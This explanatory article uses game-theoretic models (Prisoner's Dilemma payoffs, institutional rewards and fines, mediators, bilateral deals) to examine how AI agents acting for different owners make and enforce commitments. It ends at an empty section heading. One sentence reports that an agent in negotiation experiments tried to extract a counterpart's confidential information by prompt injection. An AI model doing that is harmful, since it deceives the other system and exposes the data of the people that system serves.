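# How AI agents make and enforce commitments, with and without a central coordinator

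## What a commitment is and who can enforce it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or a firm with little supervision. It may book a hotel, order stock or bargain over a price. Agents that work for different owners can often gain by cooperating, but often one of them could gain more by breaking its word after the other has done its part. Social scientists call this a commitment problem. A commitment is a step by which an agent limits its own later choices, or changes what it stands to gain or lose from them, so that others can rely on it. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that the ability to make credible commitments matters in bargaining of every kind, from trade to international conflict.

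People have built many tools and institutions to help enforce commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) mentions government-backed currency, credit cards and consumer protection rules, each of which deals with some of the ways a sale between strangers can go wrong. Software agents can use only some of these tools and institutions. Designers disagree about whether agents need a central coordinator, meaning a single third party that arranges, monitors or enforces commitments for many of them, or can do as well by making agreements directly with one another.

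### Two agents and one decision

The standard model of the problem is a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose agents A and B work for two delivery firms, and each holds traffic data the other could use. Each chooses whether to send its data (cooperate) or withhold it (defect). They choose at the same time, and only once. Each starts with a payoff of 1. Sending data lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2. The table lists A's payoff first.

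| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns A 1 more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Social dilemmas can also involve more than two players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs above and also a three-player version, in which everyone gets 1.5 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 2. Current language models also defect in such games unless something changes the rules.

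Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If both agents cooperate, either could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

Many commitments play out over several steps, and for these the Nash test is too lenient. Suppose the game has a second stage, in which each agent can give up 1 of its own payoff to destroy 2 of the other's. Both agents announce that they will cooperate and will punish a defector. A defector would end with 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating, so neither gains by deviating and the plan is a Nash equilibrium. But if A defects anyway, B has 0, and punishing A would take B down to −1, with no later round in which B could benefit from having punished. B will therefore not punish, and A can work that out beforehand. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains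 one from every point in the game, including points the agents never expect to reach, so it cannot rest on empty threats. The punishment plan fails this test, which leaves mutual defection, as before.

Talking does not help either. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that bind no one and don't directly change anyone's payoff. A can tell B that it will send its data, but B earns 1 more by defecting whether or not it believes A. Dafoe and colleagues note that the players already know everything relevant about the game, so there is no missing information for better communication to supply. Cheap talk works much better when interests agree. Two agents that only need to pick the same file format can do so with one message, since neither gains by lying.

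### Kinds of commitment

If words are not enough, something has to change the agents' options or their payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues call anything that compels an agent to keep a commitment a commitment device. They distinguish "soft" devices, which alter incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options. A deposit is a soft device. If A forfeits a deposit whenever it defects, any deposit larger than 1 outweighs the gain from defecting, so A does better to cooperate. The classic hard device is an invading force burning its own boats so that it cannot retreat. For a software agent, the equivalent might be its owner removing its ability to withhold the data.

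Devices also differ in how many agents must consent to them, and in whether the promise depends on what others do. Suppose A makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B now gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it defects. A gets 0, which is worse than if it had promised nothing. B can safely exploit the promise because it believes A will keep it. Unconditional commitments are useful when others want to follow them, as when a large firm adopts a technical standard, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma neither player wants to follow the other in cooperating.

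Now suppose A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates. B gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. A's commitment then makes A cooperate too, which resolves the dilemma.

For this to work, B must know about the commitment and trust it before choosing. Some mechanism must also detect B's move before A's becomes final. And A must be unable to back out, because once B has cooperated, A could still gain an extra 1 by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues observe that agents typically find conditional commitments much harder to construct on their own than unconditional ones, and suggest that this is because an agent must bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour.

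They suspect that most conditional commitments in society therefore require several parties to consent, as legal contracts do. Such a commitment between two agents is a bilateral agreement; one that takes effect only when three or more accept it is multilateral. Separate promises can be hard to distinguish from a joint agreement. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state commits on its own to award its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, on condition that enough other states commit to the same. Once enough states have done so, their separate promises amount to one joint commitment.

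### Joining is one decision and complying is another

An agent participates when it agrees to join a commitment before the interaction starts. It complies when it does what the commitment requires once the commitment is in force. A scheme can secure one without the other, as a small change to the game shows.

If a contract fines any member 2 for defecting, cooperating is clearly the better choice for an agent that has joined. But suppose A and B can each stay outside, and the contract binds whoever joins, regardless of what the other does. If A joins alone, it has in effect promised to cooperate unconditionally, so B defects and gets 3 while A gets 0. If both join, each gets 2. The choice to join therefore has the same payoffs as the original dilemma, so neither joins, even though any agent that joined would comply.

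The remedy is a clause under which the contract takes effect only if both agents join. An agent that joins alone now loses nothing, and joining together yields a payoff of 2 instead of 1. But if each agent expects the other to stay out, neither gains by joining, so both staying out and defecting remains an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators and repeated play can all support cooperation, but they also note that everyone defecting and rejecting any contract on offer remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

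### Four jobs

Any scheme for enforceable commitments needs someone to propose the terms, record who has joined, observe what the members do, and enforce the terms against those who break them.

Proposing the terms of a commitment determines how the gains are divided. Suppose A can bind itself to any rule, and commits to cooperate with probability 0.6 if B cooperates and to defect if B defects. B averages 1.2 by cooperating and gets 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and A averages 2.4. Both do better than under mutual defection, but A, which wrote the rule, gets nearly all the gain. Tewolde and colleagues, who had each language model draft a proposal and then put the drafts to a vote, suggest that finding good terms may be *the* critical task when agents use contracts or mediators.

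A record establishes who agreed to what, but even an excellent record does not make anyone keep the agreement. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, creates records that, in a dispute, can show what information each participant had. The protocol does not help when an agent buys something its owner did not approve, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). To establish an agent's authority to make a deal, the AI company Anthropic is considering digitally signed documents that would verify the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which cites Financial Times reporting.

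Observation and enforcement depend on each other. If a defection is detected with probability *q*, a fine of 2 reduces the defector's payoff by 2*q* on average, which outweighs the gain of 1 only when *q* is above one half. Otherwise, deterrence requires a larger fine or better monitoring. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of tamper-proof recordings from self-driving cars' sensors, which could supply evidence after an accident. Somebody would still have to examine that evidence and make the driver's insurer pay.

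### The third party behind a bilateral deal

The agents of the two delivery firms could sign a bilateral agreement with a fine of 2 for withholding data. They can write the terms themselves and each keep a copy. But B cannot take the fine from A's account, and if A insists that it sent the data, B has only its own word that A did not. In practice, enforcement depends on a court, a payment firm that holds deposits, or the platform where the agents met.

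Repeated dealing is the main exception. Suppose that after each round the same two agents play again with probability δ, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ), a single payoff of 3 followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. The agents observe and punish defection themselves, and the threat is credible because defecting is each agent's best reply once both expect defection. This works only if they expect to meet again and can see each other's moves. If partners keep changing, reputation can serve the same purpose, but every agent then needs reliable access to strangers' past conduct, which something like a public review system has to supply.

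Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how much people can take for granted in a market. It describes a week-long classified market among 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget and an agent running on the language model Claude. Once trading began, nobody consulted or overruled the agents. They listed over 500 items, haggled in ordinary language with no set protocol, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the trades from one of them. In one exchange, a seller's agent wanted about $75 for an old folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65.

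The agents bargained directly with each other, but they did little beyond proposing and accepting terms. Anthropic ran the Slack channel where the deals took place, promised the participants that the exchanges would go ahead, and settled the budgets afterwards by giving each person a gift card adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The participants then met to swap the goods with colleagues they would see again at work, so someone who sold a snowboard and failed to bring it in would have had to explain why. The 186 deals are good evidence that agents can find terms their owners will accept, but they provide almost no evidence that agents' promises hold without an employer backing them.

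Other designs make the third party explicit. In a demonstration by the technology company Cognizant, a guest's agent negotiates with a hotel's agent over a room. The guest has a maximum price and the hotel a minimum, and neither wants to reveal its limit. As Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) explains, the buyer sets out a mandate, the seller submits a sealed bid, and an "Arbiter", which is fixed rule-based code and not a language model, determines whether an agreement is possible. The two parties cannot conclude the trade without the Arbiter, and the guest must also approve it before any money moves.

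A deal can therefore be both bilateral and central, as when two agents set the terms and a central coordinator enforces them. A designer can give a coordinator any of the four jobs without the others.

### Why the choice is a practical one now

This was mostly a matter for theorists until agents began to deal with one another on behalf of real owners. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a new economic layer in which agents transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. They expect this layer to emerge spontaneously, rather than by design, if the present course continues. In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic followed its office market with a more controlled one, in which agents for employees in six offices traded books on an open trading floor.

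Colleagues swapping books are an unusually friendly group of traders. Anthropic concedes that it did not make its first marketplace especially competitive or adversarial, and that firms may give their agents very different incentives. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, NDTV Profit reports, an agent tried to extract confidential information from its counterpart by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the text the other system reads.

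Anthropic says that legal and policy frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Private rules may fill part of this gap, but Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the likely result is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If an agent on one platform cheated an agent on another, nobody would clearly be responsible for holding it to account.

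Designers have tried three broad ways to make agents' commitments hold. The first relies on a central coordinator. This may be an institution that rewards or punishes agents but leaves them to choose their own actions, or a mediator that chooses actions for agents that delegate to it or proposes terms to them. The second lets agents negotiate contracts, which are rules that, once accepted, transfer payoff between them according to what they do. The last uses cryptography instead of a trusted third party. Sun, Crapis and colleagues (2023) note that cryptographic commitment devices are already in use, and argue that earlier schemes are vulnerable to strategic behaviour by users and the mediator.

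## The case for a central institution that pays agents to join and to comply

A central institution can pay agents to join a commitment, reward those that comply with it, or fine those that break it. Han (2022), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, works out how an institution should divide a limited budget among these incentives.

The game is the delivery firms' Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Two agents that cooperate get 1 each (R), and two that defect get 0 each (P). If only one defects, it gets 2 (T) and its partner gets −1 (S). Agents meet at random in a large population and play once, so they cannot rely on repeated dealing. Before they play, each accepts or refuses a commitment to cooperate, which takes effect only if both accept.

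### Eight strategies and one budget

A strategy specifies whether the agent joins, what it does if the commitment takes effect, and what it does if there is no commitment. Each is a choice between two options, so there are eight strategies.

| Strategy | Joins? | Action under a commitment | Action without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | yes | cooperate | cooperate |
| ACD | yes | cooperate | defect |
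| ADC | yes | defect | cooperate |
| ADD | yes | defect | defect |
| NCC | no | cooperate | cooperate |
| NCD | no | cooperate | defect |
| NDC | no | defect | cooperate |
| NDD | no | defect | defect |

Most of the argument concerns three types of agent. Compliers (ACD) keep their word but don't let anyone exploit them outside a commitment. Breakers (ADD) join and then defect. Refusers (NDD) stay out and defect.

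When two agents both join, each pays half of a cost ε, which Han describes as a fee for maintaining the institution. The institution has a budget of u per agent. It pays a share of this, αu, to every agent willing to join, even one whose partner refuses. It spends the rest, (1 − α)u, on either rewarding each member that cooperates or fining each member that defects. Han assumes that a fine costs the institution exactly as much as it takes from the agent.

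### How a strategy spreads

Han's agents do not calculate what is best for them; they copy one another. An agent with average payoff f₁ compares itself with another whose payoff is f₂, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

The number β measures how strongly payoffs guide copying. Han mostly uses β = 0.1, which gives an agent a probability of 0.525, only slightly above one half, of copying a strategy that earns 1 more than its own. Agents also sometimes switch to a strategy at random. If they do so rarely, everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time, and Han measures a strategy's success by the share of time that everyone uses it.

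There are two standard tests of whether a strategy can hold its ground. It is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a few agents that switch to any other strategy earn less than the rest. In Han's results a tie is enough to fail this test. Risk dominance compares two strategies, X and Y. Write π(X, Y) for the payoff of an X agent that meets a Y agent. X is risk-dominant over Y if

π(X, X) + π(X, Y) > π(Y, X) + π(Y, Y),

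which means that X earns more when half the population uses each. In a large population, a single X agent is then more likely to convert a population of Y agents than the reverse.

### Why rewards can support a higher fee

Suppose first that the institution pays nothing for joining (α = 0) and uses its whole budget to reward compliance. A complier gets 1 − ε/2 + u when it meets another complier and −1 − ε/2 + u when it meets a breaker. A breaker gets 2 − ε/2 from a complier and −ε/2 from another breaker. Compliers are risk-dominant if their two payoffs add up to more than the breakers' two, which means 2u − ε > 2 − ε, or u > 1. The fee drops out because both kinds of agent pay it. With fines, the budget per head must also exceed 1, the amount an agent gains by defecting.

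When compliers compete with refusers, rewards favour compliance at higher fees than fines do. No commitment forms when a complier meets a refuser, so both defect and get 0, and two refusers also get 0. Compliers are therefore favoured only if two of them each earn more than 0 together. With rewards each gets 1 − ε/2 + u, which is positive if ε < 2(1 + u). With fines each gets only 1 − ε/2, because neither is fined, and this is positive if ε < 2. At u = 2, Han finds that committing and complying is favoured for any fee below 6 under rewards but only for fees below 2 under fines. The table gives the payoffs at u = 2 and a fee of 3.

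| | With rewards | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Complier that meets a complier | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Breaker that meets a complier | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Refuser that meets a complier | 0 | 0 |

Fines make breaking a commitment very unattractive, but they don't apply to agents that refuse to join. Raising the fine from 2 to 20 would not change the payoff for refusing to join or for joining and complying.

Han's simulations of 100 agents closely match these limits. Rewards produced more cooperation than fines in most cases, except when both the budget and the fee were small. With a budget of only 0.5, agents that broke their commitments or refused to join came to dominate under either policy.

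The advantage of rewards shrinks as cooperation becomes more valuable. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, the highest workable fee is 2(b − c) with fines and 2(b − c + u) with rewards. Han also checked which strategies were evolutionarily stable in 859,551 combinations of settings, with fees of up to 3. Once b was around three times c, compliance was stable about as often under fines as under rewards. This is because, when c = 1 and b = 3, fines can support any fee up to 4, which is above the highest fee Han tested.

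Agents who refuse to commit in this model still play the game, and can exploit anyone who cooperates without a commitment. Fines work better when staying out of the agreement also means giving up the joint project. Sasaki (2013) studied such projects in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*. In a compulsory project, some penalties are large enough to sustain cooperation but too small to establish it among defectors. Sasaki found that the same penalties eventually lead to cooperation if agents can opt out.

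Surprisingly, compliers benefit when agents occasionally join or refuse by accident. Without such mistakes, compliers earn exactly the same as ACC agents, which cooperate whether or not there is a commitment, so Han finds no evolutionarily stable strategy. A few accidental refusals give compliers an advantage, because ACC agents then cooperate without protection while compliers defect.

### Who pays for the rewards

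Comparing rewards and fines at the same budget makes rewards look better than they are. Once everyone complies, an institution that offers rewards of 2 must pay each agent 2 every time that agent plays, while an institution that relies on fines pays nothing. Han acknowledges that rewards may become more expensive when compliance is common. *First carrot, then stick* makes the general point that rewarding many cooperators or punishing many defectors is very costly or ineffective, because a limited budget has to cover too many agents. This suggests offering rewards while compliers are rare and relying on fines once they are common.

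Rewards can also sustain cooperation that isn't worth its cost. At a fee of 5 and a budget of 2, each of two compliers gets 1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5, so compliance can spread. But the pair gains only 2 by cooperating and spends 5 on the arrangement. If that 5 is a real cost, the arrangement makes a net loss of 3, which outside money covers. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) reports a similar result from simulations of a related game. When commitments were expensive, the population's total payoff could be negative even though most agents cooperated.

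If the members fund the rewards instead, each pays a deposit of 2 and gets it back if it complies. Two members who comply then get 1 each, minus their share of the institution's running costs, so joining is worthwhile only if those costs are below 2 per pair, the same limit as for fines. The limit for rewards is higher in Han's example only because the money comes from outside.

Han notes that deciding who contributes to the institution's budget is itself a social dilemma. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* states the usual assumption that an external decision-maker, such as the United Nations or the European Union, has money to spend. For AI agents, a marketplace that earns commission on completed deals might fill this role, but it would have reason to spend only as much as it earned from the extra compliance.

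### Paying agents to join

An institution that relies on fines can partly overcome their weakness by spending some of its budget on paying agents to join. When the fee was 3, refusers did better than compliers under fines alone. If the institution sets α = 0.4, it pays each agent 0.8 to join and has 1.2 left for fines. Complying then gives the highest payoff of the three options. Two compliers get 1 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 each, an agent that joins and defects against a complier gets 2 − 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.1, and a refuser still gets 0.

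The money left for compliance must still exceed the gain from defecting, so (1 − α)u must be greater than 1. Within that limit, the payoffs imply that at u = 2 compliers are risk-dominant for fees below 6 + 4α with rewards and below 2 + 8α with fines. Raising α increases the fee threshold twice as much with fines because compliers receive nothing from the part of the budget reserved for punishment. With rewards, two compliers get the full u however the institution divides it, so a higher α helps them only when they meet refusers.

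If α, the share of the budget spent on paying agents to join, is too large, agents join for the money and then defect. With a budget of u = 2 and α = 0.6, an agent receives 1.2 for joining, which leaves only 0.8 to reward compliance or punish a breach. An agent that defects gains 1 and loses 0.8, so it does better by defecting. In Han's simulations, agents that joined and then defected quickly became dominant once α passed its best value.

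That best value rises with the fee. With a budget of 2, paying for participation raised cooperation considerably at every fee Han tried, and it helped more under fines than under rewards. With a budget of 1, it helped only when the fee was fairly high, and at a fee of 0.5 the institution did better to spend everything on compliance. It is a little surprising that paying for participation ever helped with a budget of 1, since it left less than 1 for compliance. Presumably the agents copy one another so loosely that a small shortfall did not add many breakers, and having fewer refusers made up for them.

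For agents that reason ahead, a payment for joining can also remove the equilibrium in which each agent refuses because it expects the other to refuse. Han's institution pays αu to an agent that accepts alone, so accepting is better than refusing whatever the other does. If the remaining budget deters defection and two compliers earn more than 0, joining and complying becomes the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Even a very small α is enough to remove the equilibrium in which both refuse. Two agents could not easily copy this on their own, because the payment to a lone joiner has to come from someone other than the partner that refused.

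Institutions also need to define compliance carefully. Song and Han let agents leave the game even after joining, which gives both players a fixed payoff between 0 and 1. Without rewards, this option made agents slightly more willing to join, but cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as joining had any cost. When the payoff for leaving was low, a reward of about 0.75 for members that cooperated was enough to make cooperation dominant. A looser rule, which rewarded any member that did not defect, led some agents to join, leave at once and collect the reward. The looser rule still produced higher total payoffs when the payoff for leaving was high and the budget was small, because leaving was then a fairly good outcome for both players.

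### When two agents arrange the deal themselves

An earlier model, in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013), shows how two agents can make and enforce a commitment without a central budget. One agent proposes the commitment and pays the whole cost ε of arranging it. If the partner accepts and then defects, it must pay the proposer compensation δ. If the partner refuses, they do not play and both get 0.

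Proposers face competition from defectors and from agents that accept and then cheat. They also face free-riders, which accept and cooperate when somebody else proposes but never propose anything themselves. When two proposers meet, each pays for the deal half the time and gets 1 − ε/2 on average. A proposer that meets a free-rider gets 1 − ε, while the free-rider gets 1. Two free-riders get 0, because neither proposes and both defect. Proposers are therefore risk-dominant over free-riders if 2 − 3ε/2 > 1, which means that ε must be below two thirds. In general, Han and colleagues find that proposers need

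ε < 2(b − c)/3 and δ > c + 3ε/4.

If proposers insist that their partners share the cost, the conditions become

ε < 2(b − c) and δ > c + ε/4.

With b = 2 and c = 1, sharing the cost triples the highest workable cost from two thirds to 2, the same limit that Han later found for a central institution that uses fines. The improvement over the basic bilateral deal therefore comes from sharing, which two agents can do without an institution. An institution makes sharing routine by charging every member, whereas a proposer in a bilateral deal has to insist on it and be willing to walk away. A cost above 2 is workable only if someone outside the deal contributes money.

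The institution has a small advantage in setting penalties. A fine above 1 is enough whatever the fee, because breakers also pay the fee. In the bilateral model, cheats that meet each other arrange no deal and pay nothing, so the compensation has to make up for some of the proposer's costs. But compensation goes to the injured party, whereas under Han's fines a complier that meets a breaker loses 1 plus its half of the fee and recovers nothing. That loss may matter a lot to the firm that owns the complier.

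Real institutions can do more for the victim than either model allows. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* points out that the law can sometimes force a party to deliver what it promised, for example by repossessing an item and giving it to the victim. Legal commitments also tend to have clearer terms, so each side knows better what to expect.

The bilateral deal also relies on third parties. The 2013 model assumes that violators pay, and Han's later paper describes such transfers as relying on institutional enforcement. At a shared cost of 0.5, the agreed compensation must exceed 1.125 if violators always pay, and 2.25 if they pay only half the time. Han and colleagues account for this by multiplying the compensation δ by the probability of payment.

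A prior agreement is valuable in itself. In the same study, agents that punished defectors without one needed a penalty of about 14 to achieve as much cooperation as the commitment model, when punishment and commitment each had a cost of only 0.05. Prior agreement also limits abuse, because only agents that promised to cooperate can be punished. At higher costs, punishment without prior agreement did better than deals in which the proposer bore the whole cost, because it also penalized the free-riders.

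### Agreeing on who gets the better role

It is obvious what a commitment should require in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but less obvious in problems with several good outcomes, where each agent prefers a different one. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms that choose between a more profitable technology and a less profitable one. If they choose differently, one gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both choose the better technology, they compete and get 2 each, and if both choose the worse one, they get nothing. Choosing differently therefore yields a total of 6 instead of 4, but neither firm wants to be the one that gets 1.

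A side payment solves this. Suppose the firm that wants the better technology proposes a deal, pays an arrangement cost of 1, and gives its partner 1.5 for taking the other role. Both end up with 2.5. A well-divided deal like this is partly self-enforcing, because if the partner broke it by choosing the better technology too, it would get only 2, even before paying any compensation.

Such deals are worthwhile only if arranging them costs less than 2, the total gain from splitting the roles. They can also do harm in less competitive markets. If firms with the same technology each keep 70% of its benefit instead of half, both can choose the better technology and get 3.2 each. Their total of 6.4 is more than the 6 they would get by coordinating. In the simulations, commitments sometimes lowered the average payoff in markets like this.

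*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) puts a third party in charge of a similar arrangement. Firms that join split the fee, and the institution has a budget for paying firms to join and for rewarding compliance or fining breaches. Without outside money, the highest workable fee is still 2. In the 2020 model, proposers always paid the agreed compensation. The new model also allows a more tempting breach, in which a firm takes the better role and then refuses to compensate its partner.

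In the market just described, a firm whose partner complies gets 3 before the fee if it also complies, and 5 if it breaks the deal and keeps everything. If its partner breaks the deal, the firm gets 1 by complying and 2 by breaking it too. By the risk-dominance test, the reward or fine must exceed 1.5 to make compliance the stronger strategy. The simulations that varied spending on participation used a budget of 1, and coordination in this market stayed low however the institution divided it. The payoffs suggest that the budget was too small, although Ogbo and colleagues describe the market as one that already favours coordination.

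In a second market the prize was smaller. The better technology paid 2 to a firm that adopted it alone and 0.5 to each firm if both did. Breaking a deal in this market gains a firm 0.5 if the other complies and loses it 0.5 if the other also breaks the deal, so even a small reward is enough to make complying the better choice. With rewards, coordination stayed close to its maximum until more than 90% of the budget went on participation, whereas with fines it peaked when the share was about 60% and never rose as high. The right share for participation therefore depends on how tempting it is to break the commitment, and an institution that misjudges this can waste most of its money.

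The 2025 paper concludes that rewards consistently achieve more than punishments. Its simulations support this when the whole budget went to compliance, but the ranking was less clear when some was spent on joining. In the first market, fines did slightly better at moderate allocations, raising the frequency of coordination by up to 0.075. In the second, rewards led by up to 0.31, but fines led by 0.11 when the budget was about 0.9 and about 60% of it went to joining.

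### Punishment by a partner or by an institution

Both bilateral models leave it unclear who punishes a violator. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) compares punishment by the injured partner with punishment by an outside institution. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. In each of about 100 rounds, a developer can follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignore them and work 1.5 times as fast. Ignoring them risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything. Before the race, the two can pledge to work safely, but the pledge binds them only if both make it. The penalty for breaking it is a loss of speed.

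A partner that punishes a violator also loses some speed. Punishment works well if this loss is small compared with the violator's, but if the two losses are equal, some developers make the pledge and cheat. Developers also have an incentive to keep their own pledge but leave the punishing to others. An institution removes both problems because no competitor has to slow down to punish.

But the two systems produced similar results overall. The model also leaves out the institution's spending on enforcement, so we can't conclude from it that central enforcement is cheaper. An institution is most useful here when partners can't punish each other efficiently. Han and colleagues suggest that partners might be able to do so by damaging a violator's public reputation.

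The same model gives a reason to let agents refuse. When the chance of disaster is between one third and about 0.78, safe development is better for society but each developer prefers to rush. Enforceable pledges increase safety in this range. When the chance is below one third, rushing is better for everyone. A regulator that punished all unsafe work could then suppress useful innovation, while voluntary pledges leave developers that never made one free to continue. Being unable to fine agents that refuse was a weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it protects against an institution's mistakes when the institution can't tell in advance whether the behaviour it discourages is harmful.

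### An honest institution and agents that copy

In all these models, the institution sees every breach and always pays or punishes as promised. A real institution would face its own commitment problem. Once an agent has cooperated in return for a promised reward of 2, the institution saves 2 by not paying. Imposing fines also costs Han's institution money, so it would save by overlooking a breach. It might even profit by taking a bribe, since an agent facing a fine of 2 would pay almost 2 to avoid it.

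An institution that deals with thousands of agents has a reputation to protect, which gives it more reason to be honest than two strangers that meet once. But it also has more to gain from dishonesty, and its reputation can keep it honest only if agents can learn how it treated others. In Han's model, the institution makes no choices of its own, so the model provides no evidence on whether agents should trust one.

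Han also keeps the agents' behaviour very simple, assuming that new strategies appear so rarely that at most two compete at any time. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* drops that assumption for the bilateral version. In the one-shot game, proposers that could not tell who would accept a deal needed free-riding acceptors to help isolate defectors. Proposers that knew others' intentions beforehand could succeed without that help. Free-riders that seem only harmful when two strategies compete can therefore help proposers in a mixed population.

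AI agents that can read an institution's terms and work out their payoffs might respond more sharply to incentives than Han's imitators do. A fine would deter them only if it exceeded the gain from defecting, but even a slight excess would be enough. People responded differently in the experiment reported in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*. Fines too small to make cooperation the profitable choice still led most participants to cooperate, possibly because a fine draws attention to misbehaviour. Fines worked better than rewards alone, which brought only small improvements. This is the opposite of Han's ranking, although the participants faced a different game. We cannot tell from the equations whether agents built on language models would respond mainly to their payoffs or more as the participants did.

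## The case for a mediator that acts for the agents that delegate to it

Institutions that pay and fine agents have to predict how the agents will respond, because each agent still chooses its own action. A mediator can instead act for the agents that delegate to it. It publishes a plan that states what it will do for every possible group of delegating agents. Each agent then decides whether to delegate or choose its own action. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz set out the theory of these mediators in 2009.

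For the two delivery firms, the mediator could be a service that holds traffic data and shares each firm's data with the other only once both have uploaded it. An agent that has delegated has no later chance to break its commitment, so in choosing to participate it also chooses to comply.

### Every case in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating becomes a third option in the original game. The table again lists A's payoff first.

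| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B acts on its own, A does better by defecting than by cooperating, as before. Delegating gives A the same payoff as defecting (3 if B cooperates, 1 if B defects), because the mediator defects for A. If B delegates and A doesn't, the mediator defects for B, so A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If both delegate, A gets 2.

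Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, which means it never earns less than any other option and sometimes earns more. An agent can see that delegating is safe without predicting its partner's choice.

But both agents defecting on their own is still a Nash equilibrium. Each gets 1, and an agent that switches to delegating also gets 1, because the mediator defects for it. This equilibrium is fragile, since even a 1% chance that B will delegate gives A a small reason to delegate too. A fee can make it much more stable. If the mediator charges 0.1 even when only one agent delegates, A should delegate only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that B will too. A mediator that charges only when both agents delegate avoids this problem.

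### Comparison with advice and payments

Some coordinators can only recommend actions. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator draws a set of actions at random from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its own action. No agent gains by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. Recommendations don't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent advised to cooperate still earns 1 more by defecting. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) studies this weaker kind of coordinator, whose users may follow a suggestion or use it in some other way.

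Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues give an example in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* where the difference is very large. Suppose ten agents each have a computing job to run on one of two machines. The slow machine always costs its user 1.1. The fast machine costs each user 1 if all ten choose it and nothing otherwise. Every agent does better on the fast machine whatever the others do, so no recommendation can persuade any of them to use the slow one. All ten choose the fast machine, for a total cost of 10.

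A mediator can do much better. If all ten agents delegate, it picks one at random for the slow machine and sends the rest to the fast one. The total cost is then 1.1, or 0.11 per agent on average. If any agent refuses, the mediator sends every delegator to the fast machine, so the agent that refused has a cost of at least 1 and gains nothing by refusing.

However, advice is available in more situations because, as McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, a third party can often recommend an action it has no power to take. The service for the delivery firms needs the data itself, whereas an institution that fines them only needs to observe what they send and collect the money.

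Promises of payment can sometimes guide agents at no cost. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* describes two agents that each choose between a fast service, worth 6 to a sole user, and a slow one, worth 4. If they choose the same service, each gets half its value. A trusted third party promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast service, and to pay agent 2 the same if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does best with the fast service and agent 2 with the slow one, whatever the other does. They therefore choose different services, and the third party pays nothing.

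A third party that relies on rewards can produce the desired outcome for free only if that outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not one, so the third party would have to pay each agent at least 1 every time they cooperated. The mediator produces the same cooperation without paying anyone.

### Agents that deviate as a group

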